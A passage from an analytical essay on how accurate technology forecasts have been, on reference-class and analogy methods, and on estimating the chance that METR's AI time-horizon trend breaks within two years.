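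The strictness of the grading mattered less than one might expect. The futurist Andy Hines, surprised by the low score, graded the list again and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% had come close. Even counting the near misses as successes, about a quarter of the list failed.

The list is much better for identifying forecasts that were too optimistic than ones that were too cautious. Kahn and Wiener listed things they expected to happen, and such forecasts usually fail because the thing doesn't happen in time. An innovation that arrived in 1975 counted as a success just like one that arrived in 1999, even if they had expected it much later. Inventions they never thought of aren't on the list. So the 55% failure rate can't show that forecasters are more often too optimistic than too cautious.

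It is fairer to judge them by the confidence they expressed. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates that these innovations would arrive, and Muehlhauser doubts that they meant something weaker. They also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. They must have thought each of the 100 innovations was likelier than these, so they should have expected at least 83 to occur, but only about 45 did.

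Albright divided the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. The economist John Kay (1998) writes in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone in 1966 who extrapolated the historical pace of progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more progress than occurred. He names electronics as the only area in which such a forecaster would have expected too little.

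Kay's point qualifies the lesson from nuclear power. Giving more weight to existing trends would have improved forecasts of nuclear costs, but it would have made forecasters in 1966 too optimistic about transport.

### Early and late arrivals

Forecasts that name a year let researchers measure errors in both directions, too early and too late. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes affected the accuracy of forecasts collected from several kinds of source, including government documents. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect.

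Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, explain that a forecast counted as successful if the event took place within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 2000 about 2010, any date from 2007 to 2013 would count. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more, even though the rule gives long forecasts a wider margin. Fye and colleagues had removed forecasts for more than 20 years ahead as outliers.

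Researchers found that forecasters overestimated the time an event would take about as often as they underestimated it. This is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that forecasters are generally too cautious, but it is weakened by events that haven't happened. These have no date, so researchers must either estimate one or leave them out of the timing comparison. Suppose that out of 100 events, 30 came earlier than forecast, 30 came later, and 40 were overdue and still hadn't happened. The dated events would be evenly split between early and late, although 70 of the 100 forecasts were too optimistic.

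Vague forecasts cause a similar problem. Fye and colleagues recorded how much interpretation each forecast required, and found that those in government documents required the most. In a related study for the US Defense Department, Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, warned against forecasts without dates, measures or testable events, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

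Quantitative forecasts were the most accurate about timing, but more of the events that experts forecast had happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that expert judgment is best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods for predicting when. Forecasts about computers did better than most, as in Albright's results, and so did forecasts about robots. The researchers could not explain why.

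Kott and Perconti judged long-range forecasts more favourably. They searched for publications from the 1990s that described military technology in 2020, and excluded any that gave few technical details or no clear date. Five sources remained, including a think-tank report, a US Army project and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements from these sources, leaving out nuclear, chemical, biological, naval and air warfare.

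They also excluded vague statements, such as a "growing role of information", and reworded cautious ones as plain predictions. For example, "technology X may become available if research goes well" became "technology X will be available by 2020". Rewording makes forecasts easier to score, but it can turn a sensible remark about a possibility into a failed prediction, or give a forecaster full credit for a guess.

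Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements, with at least four assigned to each. A technology counted as available, even if it wasn't common, once any developed country had tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one experimentally. Judges could give partial credit, and the researchers settled disagreements by giving more weight to specialists and published evidence. The researchers rated overall accuracy as quite high, but found large differences between information technologies and technologies with physical effects. Their paper dates from July 2018, so the judges had to assess the forecasts before the deadline.

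This rule hides cases where a technology arrived earlier than forecast. Suppose someone forecast in 2000 that a technology would exist in 2020. Ignoring partial credit, the two scoring rules would treat that forecast as follows.

| Year the technology arrives | Error | Fye and colleagues | Kott and Perconti |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 12 years too cautious | Failure | Success |
| 2016 | 4 years too cautious | Success | Success |
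| 2024 | 4 years too hopeful | Success | Failure |
| 2032 | 12 years too hopeful | Failure | Failure |

Solar forecasters made the kind of error shown in the first row, which counts as a success under Kott and Perconti's rule. The high accuracy they report therefore shows that most of the technologies arrived, but not whether forecasters expected them too late. The rule also helps explain why their results look so much better than the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-term forecasts.

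### Is underprediction general?

An older study by Wise (1976), *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, comes closer to testing for a general bias because it includes predictions that things would stay the same. If forecasters were usually too cautious about change, those predictions should have failed more often than predictions of change. Wise checked predictions by Americans and found no significant difference in accuracy between the two kinds of prediction. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were coming true. Forecasters with technical expertise were at most slightly more accurate than those without it.

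A much smaller example has the same advantage. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 study that listed 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved correct. Forecasts of what won't happen are rare in these collections, though they would best reveal excessive caution.

Underprediction is therefore common for some technologies but not for technology in general. It is well documented for solar power, wind power and batteries in recent decades, and for American oil and gas after the shale boom. Forecasts of nuclear costs and many of the hopes of the 1960s were too optimistic. Forecasts that gave a date for an event seem to have erred about equally in both directions, though they may have been too optimistic overall if overdue events are counted.

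Scores also depend on the forecaster. Dan Luu, who graded the predictions of several well-known futurists, gives Ray Kurzweil an accuracy of 7% and says he relied on the belief that exponential progress must continue. Hines reports that Kurzweil claimed to have been exactly right 78% of the time. This gap is a good reason not to let forecasters grade themselves. By Luu's grading, Kurzweil's confidence in exponential progress led to many failed predictions even though he concentrated on computing, the field where forecasts usually do best.

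Recent forecasts of AI benchmarks have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter. The institute had earlier found that experts and skilled generalist forecasters underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks.

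Nobody has yet shown what distinguishes the technologies that experts underestimate. One possible explanation is modularity, or production in many small, identical units. Solar panels and batteries are modular in this sense, while nuclear plants are large and few in number. This explanation fits the best-known energy cases, but people proposed it knowing how those cases had turned out, and it doesn't obviously cover shale.

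Meng and colleagues set up a better test by publishing forecasts of 2030 costs for ten energy technologies, using both expert surveys and formulas. The formulas give lower costs than the experts for the more modular technologies and higher costs for the less modular ones. The experts' ranges are generally narrower. Because the researchers chose the technologies before anyone knew their 2030 costs, the test will include all ten results, however they turn out.

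## Experiments on how people choose comparison cases

Scored forecasts show how often people were wrong about a technology, but not what they compared it with. People arguing about a trend tend to think of one or two cases, such as solar power or the airspeed record, and seldom consult a database of 1,757 technologies. Psychologists and management researchers have studied how people, mostly in business, find such cases and whether following a set procedure improves their forecasts.

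### Cases that suit the argument

Stock analysts leave a written record of their comparisons. An analyst can value a company by multiplying its yearly profit by the ratio of price to profit at similar companies, called peers. A company that earns $10 million is worth $150 million if its peers trade at 15 times their profits, but $200 million if they trade at 20 times. An analyst who wants to call a company cheap can therefore choose peers with high ratios.

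*Analysts' choice of peer companies*, the first large-scale study of how analysts choose peers, found that they pick companies with high valuations on average. The researchers screened more than 2,500 reports by hand, according to CFA Institute. The tendency varied with analysts' incentives and ability, but the researchers found only partial support for the idea that analysts choose strategically. Some may think of successful companies first, which would produce the same bias unintentionally.

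An analyst can choose a peer that closely resembles the company and still bias the valuation by passing over cheaper companies that resemble it just as much. CFA Institute measures how similar two companies are by dividing the number of accounting items both report by the number either reports. By this measure, analysts' chosen peers score 0.68 on average.

More recent evidence comes from executive pay, where motive is a more likely explanation than memory. Companies compare their chief executive's pay with pay at peer firms, and some use the same firms to judge performance. *Peer Firm Selection and Executive Compensation* (2025) reports that many companies can choose peers that perform poorly but pay their executives well. Compared with these peers, a chief executive looks both successful and underpaid. The practice was more common where the chief executive had more influence.

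Officials sometimes stop looking once they have found a reassuring case. Green and Armstrong's *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Maine after comparing it with Milford Haven, a British oil port. The agency considered the port the most comparable site and looked no further, although it had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

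### The outside view

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid choices and bold forecasts* that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of earlier ones, a tendency they call the *inside view*. It leads people to forecast from their own plan, which rarely includes delays they can't foresee. An *outside view* forecast starts from what happened in similar cases.

Their best-known example concerns a team, including Daniel Kahneman, that was designing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member estimated how long the team would need to prepare its proposal, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member to think of similar teams. He recalled that about 40% of them had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The experienced member had known these facts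 about other teams when he made his own estimate, but hadn't used them.

The 40% failure rate matters as much as the seven-year duration, because someone who had looked up only completed curricula would have forecast the duration well but missed the large chance that the project would never be finished.

In the late 1970s Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed combining the two views with the formula that corrects a measured rate for regression to the mean. The forecaster starts from the class average and moves a fraction r of the way towards their own estimate, where r reflects how well such estimates have tracked results in the past. If completed projects took eight years on average, a team estimates two years and r is 0.2, the corrected estimate is 6.8 years.

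The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a method for public works called *reference class forecasting*. A planner picks a class of completed projects, works out how far each one missed its forecast, and adjusts the new forecast accordingly. For example, if 16 out of 20 earlier tunnels overran their budgets by 45% or less, a planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget adds 45% to the estimate. Flyvbjerg writes in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in April 2005.

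### Private-equity returns and film revenues

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested whether more cases lead to better forecasts. One of their two studies involved private-equity investors, who buy companies to improve and resell them. In that study, a reference class worked better than a few familiar analogies.

McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes what appears to be the same experiment. The investors traced the path of a current investment from beginning to end, noting the steps and milestones it would need to meet its targets. Their median forecast was a return of about 50%. They then filled in a table of similar kinds of investment, with the average return for each kind and how their own deal compared in quality. Their forecast was more than double the return on the most similar investments.

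Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, which draws on David Epstein's book *Range*, gives a smaller gap. It reports that investors forecast returns 50% higher for their own deals than for similar outside deals, rather than more than 100% higher. When reminded of the gap, they sharply lowered their forecasts. Neither account compares the new forecasts with the deals' actual returns, so although both show that a wider set of cases made investors less optimistic, they don't show how much more accurate it made them.

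The film study has a clearer yardstick, because studios' box-office revenues are public. As Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, explain, ordinary filmgoers read a short summary of each of 19 films, including its plot and stars, and rated its similarity to earlier films. The researchers then averaged the revenues of the earlier films, giving the most similar ones the most weight:

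forecast = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + …)/(s₁ + s₂ + …)

Here y is an earlier film's revenue and s is its similarity rating. If three earlier films earned $20 million, $60 million and $200 million, and their ratings are 8, 5 and 1, the forecast is $47 million, compared with a plain average of $93 million.

These forecasts were on average twice as accurate as those from expert opinion and standard regression, which predicts revenue from features such as a film's budget. They were especially good at identifying films that would earn little, perhaps because a dissimilar blockbuster gets little weight in the average.

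Lovallo reports a larger difference in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, an interview. With 40 comparison films and the similarity ratings added to the usual regression, the average error was 25%, while a studio head had put the studio's own error at 100%. But the 100% figure was an offhand remark, and the studio head's example, a film expected to make $100 million that made $50 million or $150 million, implies an error of 50% of the forecast. The twofold improvement is the safer figure, though it rests on only 19 films.

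The method also benefited from an unusually complete record, since even flops have box-office figures. A list of well-remembered films might omit the $20 million film in the example, which would raise the forecast from $47 million to $83 million. Weighting by similarity can't correct for a case missing from the record.

### Structured analogies

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong wanted to use experts' knowledge of past cases without relying on their judgment of what those cases implied. In their procedure, an administrator describes the situation and recruits experts. The experts list as many similar cases as they can, rate each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and match each case's outcome to one of several possible outcomes of the new situation. The administrator then applies a fixed rule to produce the forecast. In their test, the rule was to forecast the outcome matched to the case the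 expert rated most similar.

They tried this on eight real conflicts, disguising those that had already ended. In one, nurses threatened to strike, and in another, a country threatened to bomb its neighbour's new dam. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Experts' own forecasts after listing cases | 42% |
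| Fixed rule, all experts who listed a case | 46% |
| Fixed rule, experts who listed one case | 38% |
| Fixed rule, experts who listed two or more | 56% |

The figure was 60% for experts who listed at least two cases and knew the closest one from direct experience, though this comes from only 23 forecasts. The journal version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), gives the same 32%, 46% and 60%.

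The experts often made forecasts that contradicted the cases they had just listed. This happened in 22 instances, and only 25% of these forecasts were right, while the fixed rule would have been right 45% of the time. Discussing the problem with colleagues made no difference, and experts with at least five years' experience in conflict management did slightly worse than the others.

Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and their comparison has a selection effect. They asked some experts for similar cases, and when these experts couldn't think of any, moved their forecasts to the unaided group. The moved forecasts make up 44 of the 106 unaided forecasts, including all of those for two conflicts. One of these was the conflict over the dam, where structured analogies had their largest lead.

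Suppose we leave out those two conflicts and group the remaining experts by what Green and Armstrong had asked them to do. Roughly calculated, the experts they asked for comparison cases were then right about 43% of the time, and the others about 32%. The advantage shrinks only slightly, but even the full set of eight conflicts is a small sample.

The benefit of listing several cases is harder to interpret, because experts who could think of two or more may have understood the conflict better to begin with. Asking other experts for a second case might therefore not raise their accuracy to 56%.

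Green and Armstrong report mixed results from earlier tests. In a 1994 experiment, 123 people estimated how long a computer assignment would take them. Those who first recalled similar tasks were twice as likely to finish within their estimate, and recalling them helped most when people also described how those tasks related to the assignment. But in a 1993 test on two products, a formal method of comparing sales promotions with past ones did no better than an expert buyer.

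### One case, many classes

Even someone with a complete record has to decide which cases belong in the comparison. The logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any individual has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, each with its own frequencies. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among these classes the *reference class problem*.

A single company takeover can belong to several reference classes with different success rates. About two-thirds of takeovers have failed to create value for the buyer, according to *Michael Mauboussin* (Hopkins, 2018), a summary of a paper by the investment strategist of that name. But buyers do better when they pay in cash or pay only a small premium over the market price. A buyer who pays a large premium in cash therefore belongs to one class with a better record than average and another with a worse one.

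The frequency in each of two classes isn't enough to work out how likely a technology that belongs to both is to keep improving. Suppose 40 of 50 technologies in one class kept improving, but only 15 of 50 in another, and that five technologies belong to both. All five could have kept improving, or none of them, without changing either total.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest reference class with reliable statistics, which still requires judging when there is too little data. *Looking Outside A Fresh Approach to Project Management*, in strategy+business, describes a demand forecast for a rail project that drew on 475 transport projects and a subset of 62 of them. A subset can fit the new project better, but its frequencies are less precise.

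Critics object that using reference classes only shifts the argument to which class to use. In one online debate about AI risk, a participant complained that others were judging AI by the record of technology in general, when it could equally count as a weapon or an alien mind. Another replied that the broad class is the only defensible one for something that doesn't exist yet. Both could cite a frequency from their chosen class, but that wouldn't show which class was right.

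Hindsight makes choosing a reference class look easier than it is. According to McKinsey Quarterly, the correct reference class can reduce errors by 70% and would have helped the music company EMI, which lost money on its pioneering medical scanner. In the McKinsey interview, Lovallo suggests comparing EMI with other newcomers to medical devices, whose chance of success was low. But in the 1970s, EMI's managers could have compared the company with inventors who had a Nobel-worthy technology instead.

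As one remedy, Lovallo advises the whole team, including its most senior decision-maker, to agree on the comparison cases before doing the analysis, so that nobody can replace them if the result is unwelcome. This is harder with famous trends, such as those in solar power and airspeed, because everyone already knows how they turned out. The team would instead have to agree on an inclusion rule, such as every series in a given archive with twenty years of data by 1990, before finding out which trends it includes.

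A forecaster can also report estimates from several reference classes. If one class gives 80% and another gives 30%, readers can see how much the answer depends on the choice of class. But a forecaster can bias this list too, for example by including three versions of the class that gives the answer they prefer.

Similarity ratings offer a compromise between broad and narrow classes, and they worked well for films. They did not help when Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all the cases their experts had listed. The three methods that used the ratings were right 39% or 40% of the time. The fourth, which chose the outcome with the most cases, was right 40% of the time. Forecasts based on only the most similar case were more accurate, at 46%.

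The difference may come from who chose the cases. The film researchers supplied a common set, which filmgoers with no stake in the result rated, whereas each conflict expert rated a short list drawn from memory. In both studies, the raters could know how the earlier cases had ended, which may have affected how similar those cases seemed to the new one. To prevent this, a researcher could describe each earlier case only up to the point that the new one has reached.

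Considering more cases later may not undo the influence of the first one. In a series of experiments on forecasting new products, analogies still affected people's judgment after they had considered counter-analogies. Someone who first compares AI to solar power may therefore keep giving that comparison too much weight after seeing a full database of technology trends.

### From films to technology trends

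None of these experiments involved a technology trend lasting decades. A film earns most of its revenue within months, and studios release enough films to provide dozens of completed comparisons. Long technology trends are fewer, often share causes, and may still be under way when a forecaster needs their outcomes. The film method could therefore lose much of its advantage for such trends.

The experiments also mostly concern people who were too optimistic about their own projects. The investors, for example, lowered their forecasts after seeing similar deals. Experts on solar power and batteries, however, had been too cautious, and none of these studies tested whether a wider set of cases would make such experts more accurate or only more optimistic.

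A procedure for choosing comparison cases may also help less when people want a particular answer. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) distinguish bad project forecasts caused by honest misjudgment from those caused by deliberate misrepresentation. An honestly mistaken planner has reason to welcome a list of similar projects, but one who is misleading investors has reason to look for a different list.

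Some people would rather not have a list of comparison cases. The studio head in Lovallo's story usually compared a new film with one earlier film, and never with more than two. Lovallo offered to forecast the studio's next films and charge only if the forecasts helped. The studio head declined, saying that the job lasted only a few years and that it was better not to have evidence of what the studio should have done differently.

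## The AI trend set against each collection

A forecaster who wants more than one or two familiar cases can choose among several collections, but each includes different technologies and measures something different about them.

| Collection | How a case got in | What it measures | Cases | Result | Likely direction of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's list | Someone predicted the levelling-off too early | Mixed trends | 3 | All outlasted the prediction | Towards trends that last |
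| AI Impacts' search for jumps | Someone suspected a jump, and data existed | Mostly records | 38 | 12 had a large, robust jump | Towards jumps |
| AI Impacts' plateau list | Progress visibly stopped | Mostly records | 11 series | 18 plateaus | Towards stops |
| Farmer and Lafond | Someone published a cost series, and the cost clearly fell | Unit cost | 53 | Errors grow predictably with the forecast horizon | Towards trends that last |
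| Singh and colleagues | A pair of patent classes shared at least 100 patents | Estimated improvement rate | 1,757 | 83% improve by less than 25% a year | Probably towards fast improvement |
| Wagenvoort | Growth had levelled off | Mostly diffusion | 120 | Forecasts made at 5% of the ceiling are typically off by a factor of 2.5 | Towards successes, all of them finished |
| EIA's 2022 review | The agency projects it regularly | Energy quantities and prices | 31 comparisons | Projections were mostly too high in 20 | Little selection for famous errors |
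| Kahn and Wiener's list | Two forecasters thought it very likely | Arrival by 2000 | 100 | About 45% arrived | Towards hopes that failed |

Averaging these results would not cancel the biases, because the collections measure different things. For example, the cost series show how large forecast errors are, while Wagenvoort's database shows what growth looks like when it ends.

The minimum data requirements are a particular problem for comparisons with AI. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data, and Wagenvoort required at least ten data points. The AI trend started in 2019 and is nearly eight years old. If records start when the technology does, nearly every technology in those databases had to last about two years longer than the AI trend has so far to be included.

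### Matching AI measures to the collections

AI has separate trends in price, number of users and performance, which are easy to mix up but need different comparisons. The solar chart in Alexander's list shows installations, a measure of diffusion, while METR's plot shows the best performance so far.

The price of a model's output belongs with the cost curves if the quality stays the same. Suppose a company charges $10 for a million words from its best model. A year later, it charges $2 for equally good output and $15 for output from its new, better model. The price has fallen by 80% if we hold quality constant, or risen by 50% if we follow the company's best model. Farmer and Lafond had the same problem with television sets.

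At fixed quality, the drift in price is roughly the drift in the cost of computing plus the drift in how much computing the task needs. If computing gets cheaper at the rate of memory chips, −0.45 a year, and better methods contribute another −0.70, the total is −1.15. If methods stopped improving, the price would still fall by 36% a year. A price trend with two such sources is more likely to slow than to stop.

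The number of users belongs with Wagenvoort's diffusion curves. A service with a billion users can double only three more times in a world of 8 billion people, so its user growth must slow before long. That slowdown would not be evidence about how capable the models will become. People could also keep using AI more after nearly everyone has tried it.

METR's time horizon trend is most similar to AI Impacts' performance records, because it follows the best model at each date. Like those records, it can stay flat because nobody took a measurement. METR doesn't test every model, and in mid-2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon.

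However, AI progress is less likely to stop for lack of demand than the list of records suggests. Governments stopped paying to send people farther from Earth, but AI companies have customers who pay for better models.

### The chance of a break within two years

We can use several collections to estimate how likely the time-horizon trend is to break within two years. Each estimate needs its own assumptions and its own definition of a break.

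The Lindy rule gives 22%, counting the trend's age from 2019 to May 2026. By December 2026 the trend was more than half a year older, which lowers the figure to about 20%. The rule assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life, and the figure comes from that assumption rather than from a count of past trends.

The plateau list does involve counting. Its 23 periods of progress averaged 20 years, which makes about 460 years of progress, and progress stopped 18 times:

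stops per year of progress = 18/460 = 0.039

chance of a stop within two years = 1 − e^(−2 × 0.039) = 7.5%

This assumes that a trend's risk of stopping in a given year doesn't depend on its age. Under the Lindy rule, that risk falls with age, and the risk of stopping within two years doesn't fall to 7.5% until a trend is about 25 years old.

The list contains a little evidence about trends of AI's age. By AI Impacts' dates, about twenty periods of progress lasted at least seven years. Two of them, in land speed and light intensity, stopped at seven years, and none stopped at eight or nine. The risk of a trend that age stopping within two years is therefore about 10% if we include the stops at seven years and zero if we don't. A researcher read the dates off graphs, so an error of a year or so could change the result.

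Even if the 18 stops were independent, chance alone would leave a range of about 4.5% to 12% around the 7.5%. A larger list would narrow this range, but the 7.5% still wouldn't be a measured frequency for technology in general, because the list left out series without a plateau and drew heavily on a search for abrupt changes. The list also doesn't include any pause shorter than five years. A two-year pause in AI progress would upset many forecasts, but AI Impacts probably wouldn't have listed it.

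Wagenvoort's database can't be used to estimate the probability that the AI trend will level off, because everything in it did. But we can use his growth formula to calculate how close the ceiling would have to be for growth to slow soon. If the time horizon is now 40 hours, is growing tenfold a year and follows his curve, its growth rate will halve within two years with any ceiling less than about 120 times the present level. The logistic curve gives a similar figure, about 105.

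A ceiling at 120 times the present level would be 120 work weeks, or a little over two years of one person's work. It is unknown whether AI has such a limit, but METR's measure might have one. METR counts only coherent tasks that can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as separate one-hour tasks. There may be few coherent tasks that take one person more than two years, and hardly any that METR could pay people to complete for comparison.

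### The random-walk forecast

Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a range of outcomes instead of a single chance of stopping. It needs a drift, a volatility and the number of past changes. A doubling time of seven months gives a drift of

ln 2 × 12/7 = 1.19 a year

This is faster than any of the 66 cost series, the fastest of which is DNA sequencing at 0.84. METR gives a more exact doubling time of 196 days, which would make the drift 1.29.

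The volatility is harder to get. One estimate comes from Farmer and Lafond's link between speed and volatility. Ignoring the minus sign on a falling cost, their straight-line fit is

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × drift

If this held for AI, its volatility would be 0.92. With seven yearly changes observed, the forecast for two years ahead is

median rise = e^(2 × 1.19) ≈ 11-fold

standard deviation of the logarithm = 0.92 × √(2 + 2²/7) = 1.48

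Since e^1.48 is 4.4, one standard deviation either way runs from 2.5 times the present level to 47 times.

A break here means that the horizon doubles less than half as many times as the trend implies. If the trend is a doubling every seven months, a break over two years means the horizon grows less than 3.3-fold, and the chance of that is 21%. The closeness of this figure to the Lindy figure is a coincidence.

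Faisal relays a current doubling time of about 3.6 months, which gives a drift of 2.31. The table also includes a second fit from Farmer and Lafond, a straight line through the logarithms of drift and volatility, which implies less volatility when drift is high.

| Doubling time | Fit | Volatility | Median rise in two years | One standard deviation, as a factor | Chance of a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
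| 7 months | Straight line | 0.92 | 11-fold | 4.4 | 21% |
| 7 months | Logarithmic | 0.57 | 11-fold | 2.5 | 10% |
| 3.6 months | Straight line | 1.78 | 100-fold | 17 | 21% |
| 3.6 months | Logarithmic | 0.93 | 100-fold | 4.4 | 6% |

With the straight-line fit, the chance of a break is 21% at either pace, because volatility rises almost in proportion to the drift. At the current pace, starting from a 40-hour work week, the range after two years within one standard deviation either way is about six weeks to about 35 years of work.

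Both fits extrapolate well beyond the cost data, which contain no trend as fast as the time horizon's. One reason to prefer the straight-line fit is that its estimate depends less on METR's choice of unit. METR used human working time, but it could have plotted the square root of task length instead, which would halve both the drift and the volatility. That change shouldn't affect the chance of a break. It hardly does under the straight-line fit, but under the logarithmic fit it would raise the chance at the current pace from 6% to 10%.

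We can also compare these volatilities with how much the AI trend has varied. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. Together with the current 3.6 months, these give yearly drifts of 1.37, 1.87 and 2.31, with a standard deviation of only 0.47. With that volatility, the chance of a break would be 6% at the seven-month pace and about 0.1% at the current one.

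I would not trust the 0.1%.

Each of the three drifts comes from a line fitted through several models, which smooths out much of the noise. The drifts also rise every year instead of scattering around a constant value, so a random walk with constant drift doesn't describe them well.

Other assumptions in the table make the ranges too narrow. If shocks carried over between years as strongly as in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, the factor of 4.4 in the top row would become 5.8. The fast pace dates only from 2024, and if three yearly changes are counted instead of seven, the factor of 17 becomes 26. Three changes are too few to estimate the volatility from the same data, because Farmer and Lafond's small-sample correction, (m − 1)/(m − 3), would divide by zero.

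### The October 2026 critique

All these calculations take METR's time horizons at face value. In an October 2026 critique of how METR estimates them, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They don't dispute the exponential growth.

They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, and in a second version they also estimated each task's difficulty separately. To test both versions, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the models on four and predicted success on the fifth. Both versions did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy scores.

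Most of the improvement came from AI models in the middle of the plot, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where the curve is nearly flat. The new method moved some of these models' horizons outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The old and new methods nearly agree on the strongest models, which are at the end of the plot that people extrapolate from.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts add less information than METR's method assumes. If attempts were independent, a model would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks. The observed figure was 83%.

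They estimated each model's general ability on these tasks, without converting it to human time, and rescaled the estimates to fit METR's plot. The rescaled estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the researchers' own improved horizons did. METR's trend may therefore be a better record of steadily rising ability than of task length.

This matters for the next two years because nobody knows how difficulty increases beyond the 30-hour tasks in the data. Suppose each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty up to 30 hours and two units after that, while AI ability keeps rising by 3.3 units a year. The time horizon would grow tenfold a year up to 30 hours, then about threefold a year. The plot would show a break even though AI was still improving at the same rate. If difficulty levelled off instead, the plot would show a sudden acceleration.

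ErnestScribbler raises the related concern that if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. This could bias the doubling time, but only METR has the data to test whether it did.

### Was the time horizon picked for its steepness?

If people singled out the time horizon because it rose steeply, regression to the mean applies to it too. There was a good reason to invent the measure apart from its slope because, as Ge and colleagues explain, a benchmark scored as a percentage can't go above 100% and so can't show whether progress is exponential. But many people have heard of METR's plot because it rises so steeply, and measures that rose slowly attracted less attention.

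A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. With a volatility of 0.92 and seven yearly changes, the standard error of the drift is 0.35. If the time horizon were the fastest-growing of 20 independent measures with the same true drift, its measured drift would typically be 1.9 standard errors too high. The true drift would then be about 0.54, and the doubling time would be 15 months instead of seven. But this correction is probably much too large, because the measures all test the same AI models and so aren't independent.

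METR found similar trends in other fields, though at very different levels. This is evidence that the trend doesn't just reflect a lucky choice of software tasks. However, the method only works where the time a task takes humans predicts whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found this relationship to be weak for questions about videos, and that other researchers found it to be weak across a broad range of paid work. Fields like these could be missing from the evidence for exponential growth because the measure doesn't work there.

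Data from inside AI companies give more reason for doubt. Naam compares OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with an extrapolation of METR's measure. The extrapolation put the horizon at 26.7 hours for an 80% success rate on 1 September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation did.

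Four months is a short period, and staff may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Still, someone who started with the internal figures would look for precedents for a much slower trend. Tasks that call for judgment also suggest that progress is uneven. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that companies find it harder to train models on tasks where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

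### Knowledge of AI's inputs

None of these collections reflects what AI companies are doing now. One view is that forecasters should therefore give more weight to what they know about AI's inputs, such as chips, power, data and research, than to any class of past trends. For example, the number of chips on order is better evidence about AI in 2028 than the history of Japanese beer prices.

Examining a trend's inputs can also reveal a limit that isn't visible in the trend line. Suppose spending on AI computing is 1% of the world economy and triples every year. After five years it would be more than twice today's world economy, so that source of growth must slow well before then. Training data may also run short if models use human writing faster than people produce it.

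Defenders of extrapolation reply that lists of inputs tend to leave out whatever comes next. Ge and colleagues recall that many researchers thought AI was levelling off before companies began training models to reason. Their own model, which included no advance after reasoning, soon underestimated progress too. Defenders add that when one input runs short, money and ambition push people to look for substitutes.

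These examples come from people who underestimated AI, but reasoning from inputs can also lead to forecasts that are too high. ryan_greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments that heavy company spending on reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, fell far short, and no model reached eight hours until Claude Opus 4.6, about six months later.

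A forecaster can combine evidence about inputs with past cases by using the odds formula applied earlier to selection effects. Suppose past cases suggest a 15% chance of a break, or odds of 3 to 17. The forecaster then learns that companies have secured enough chips and power for two more years of growth. If such news comes before 90% of continuations and 60% of breaks, the odds fall by a third, to 2 to 17, and the chance of a break falls to about 11%. Raising the chance of a break from 15% to 50% would take evidence nearly six times as likely before a break as before a continuation.

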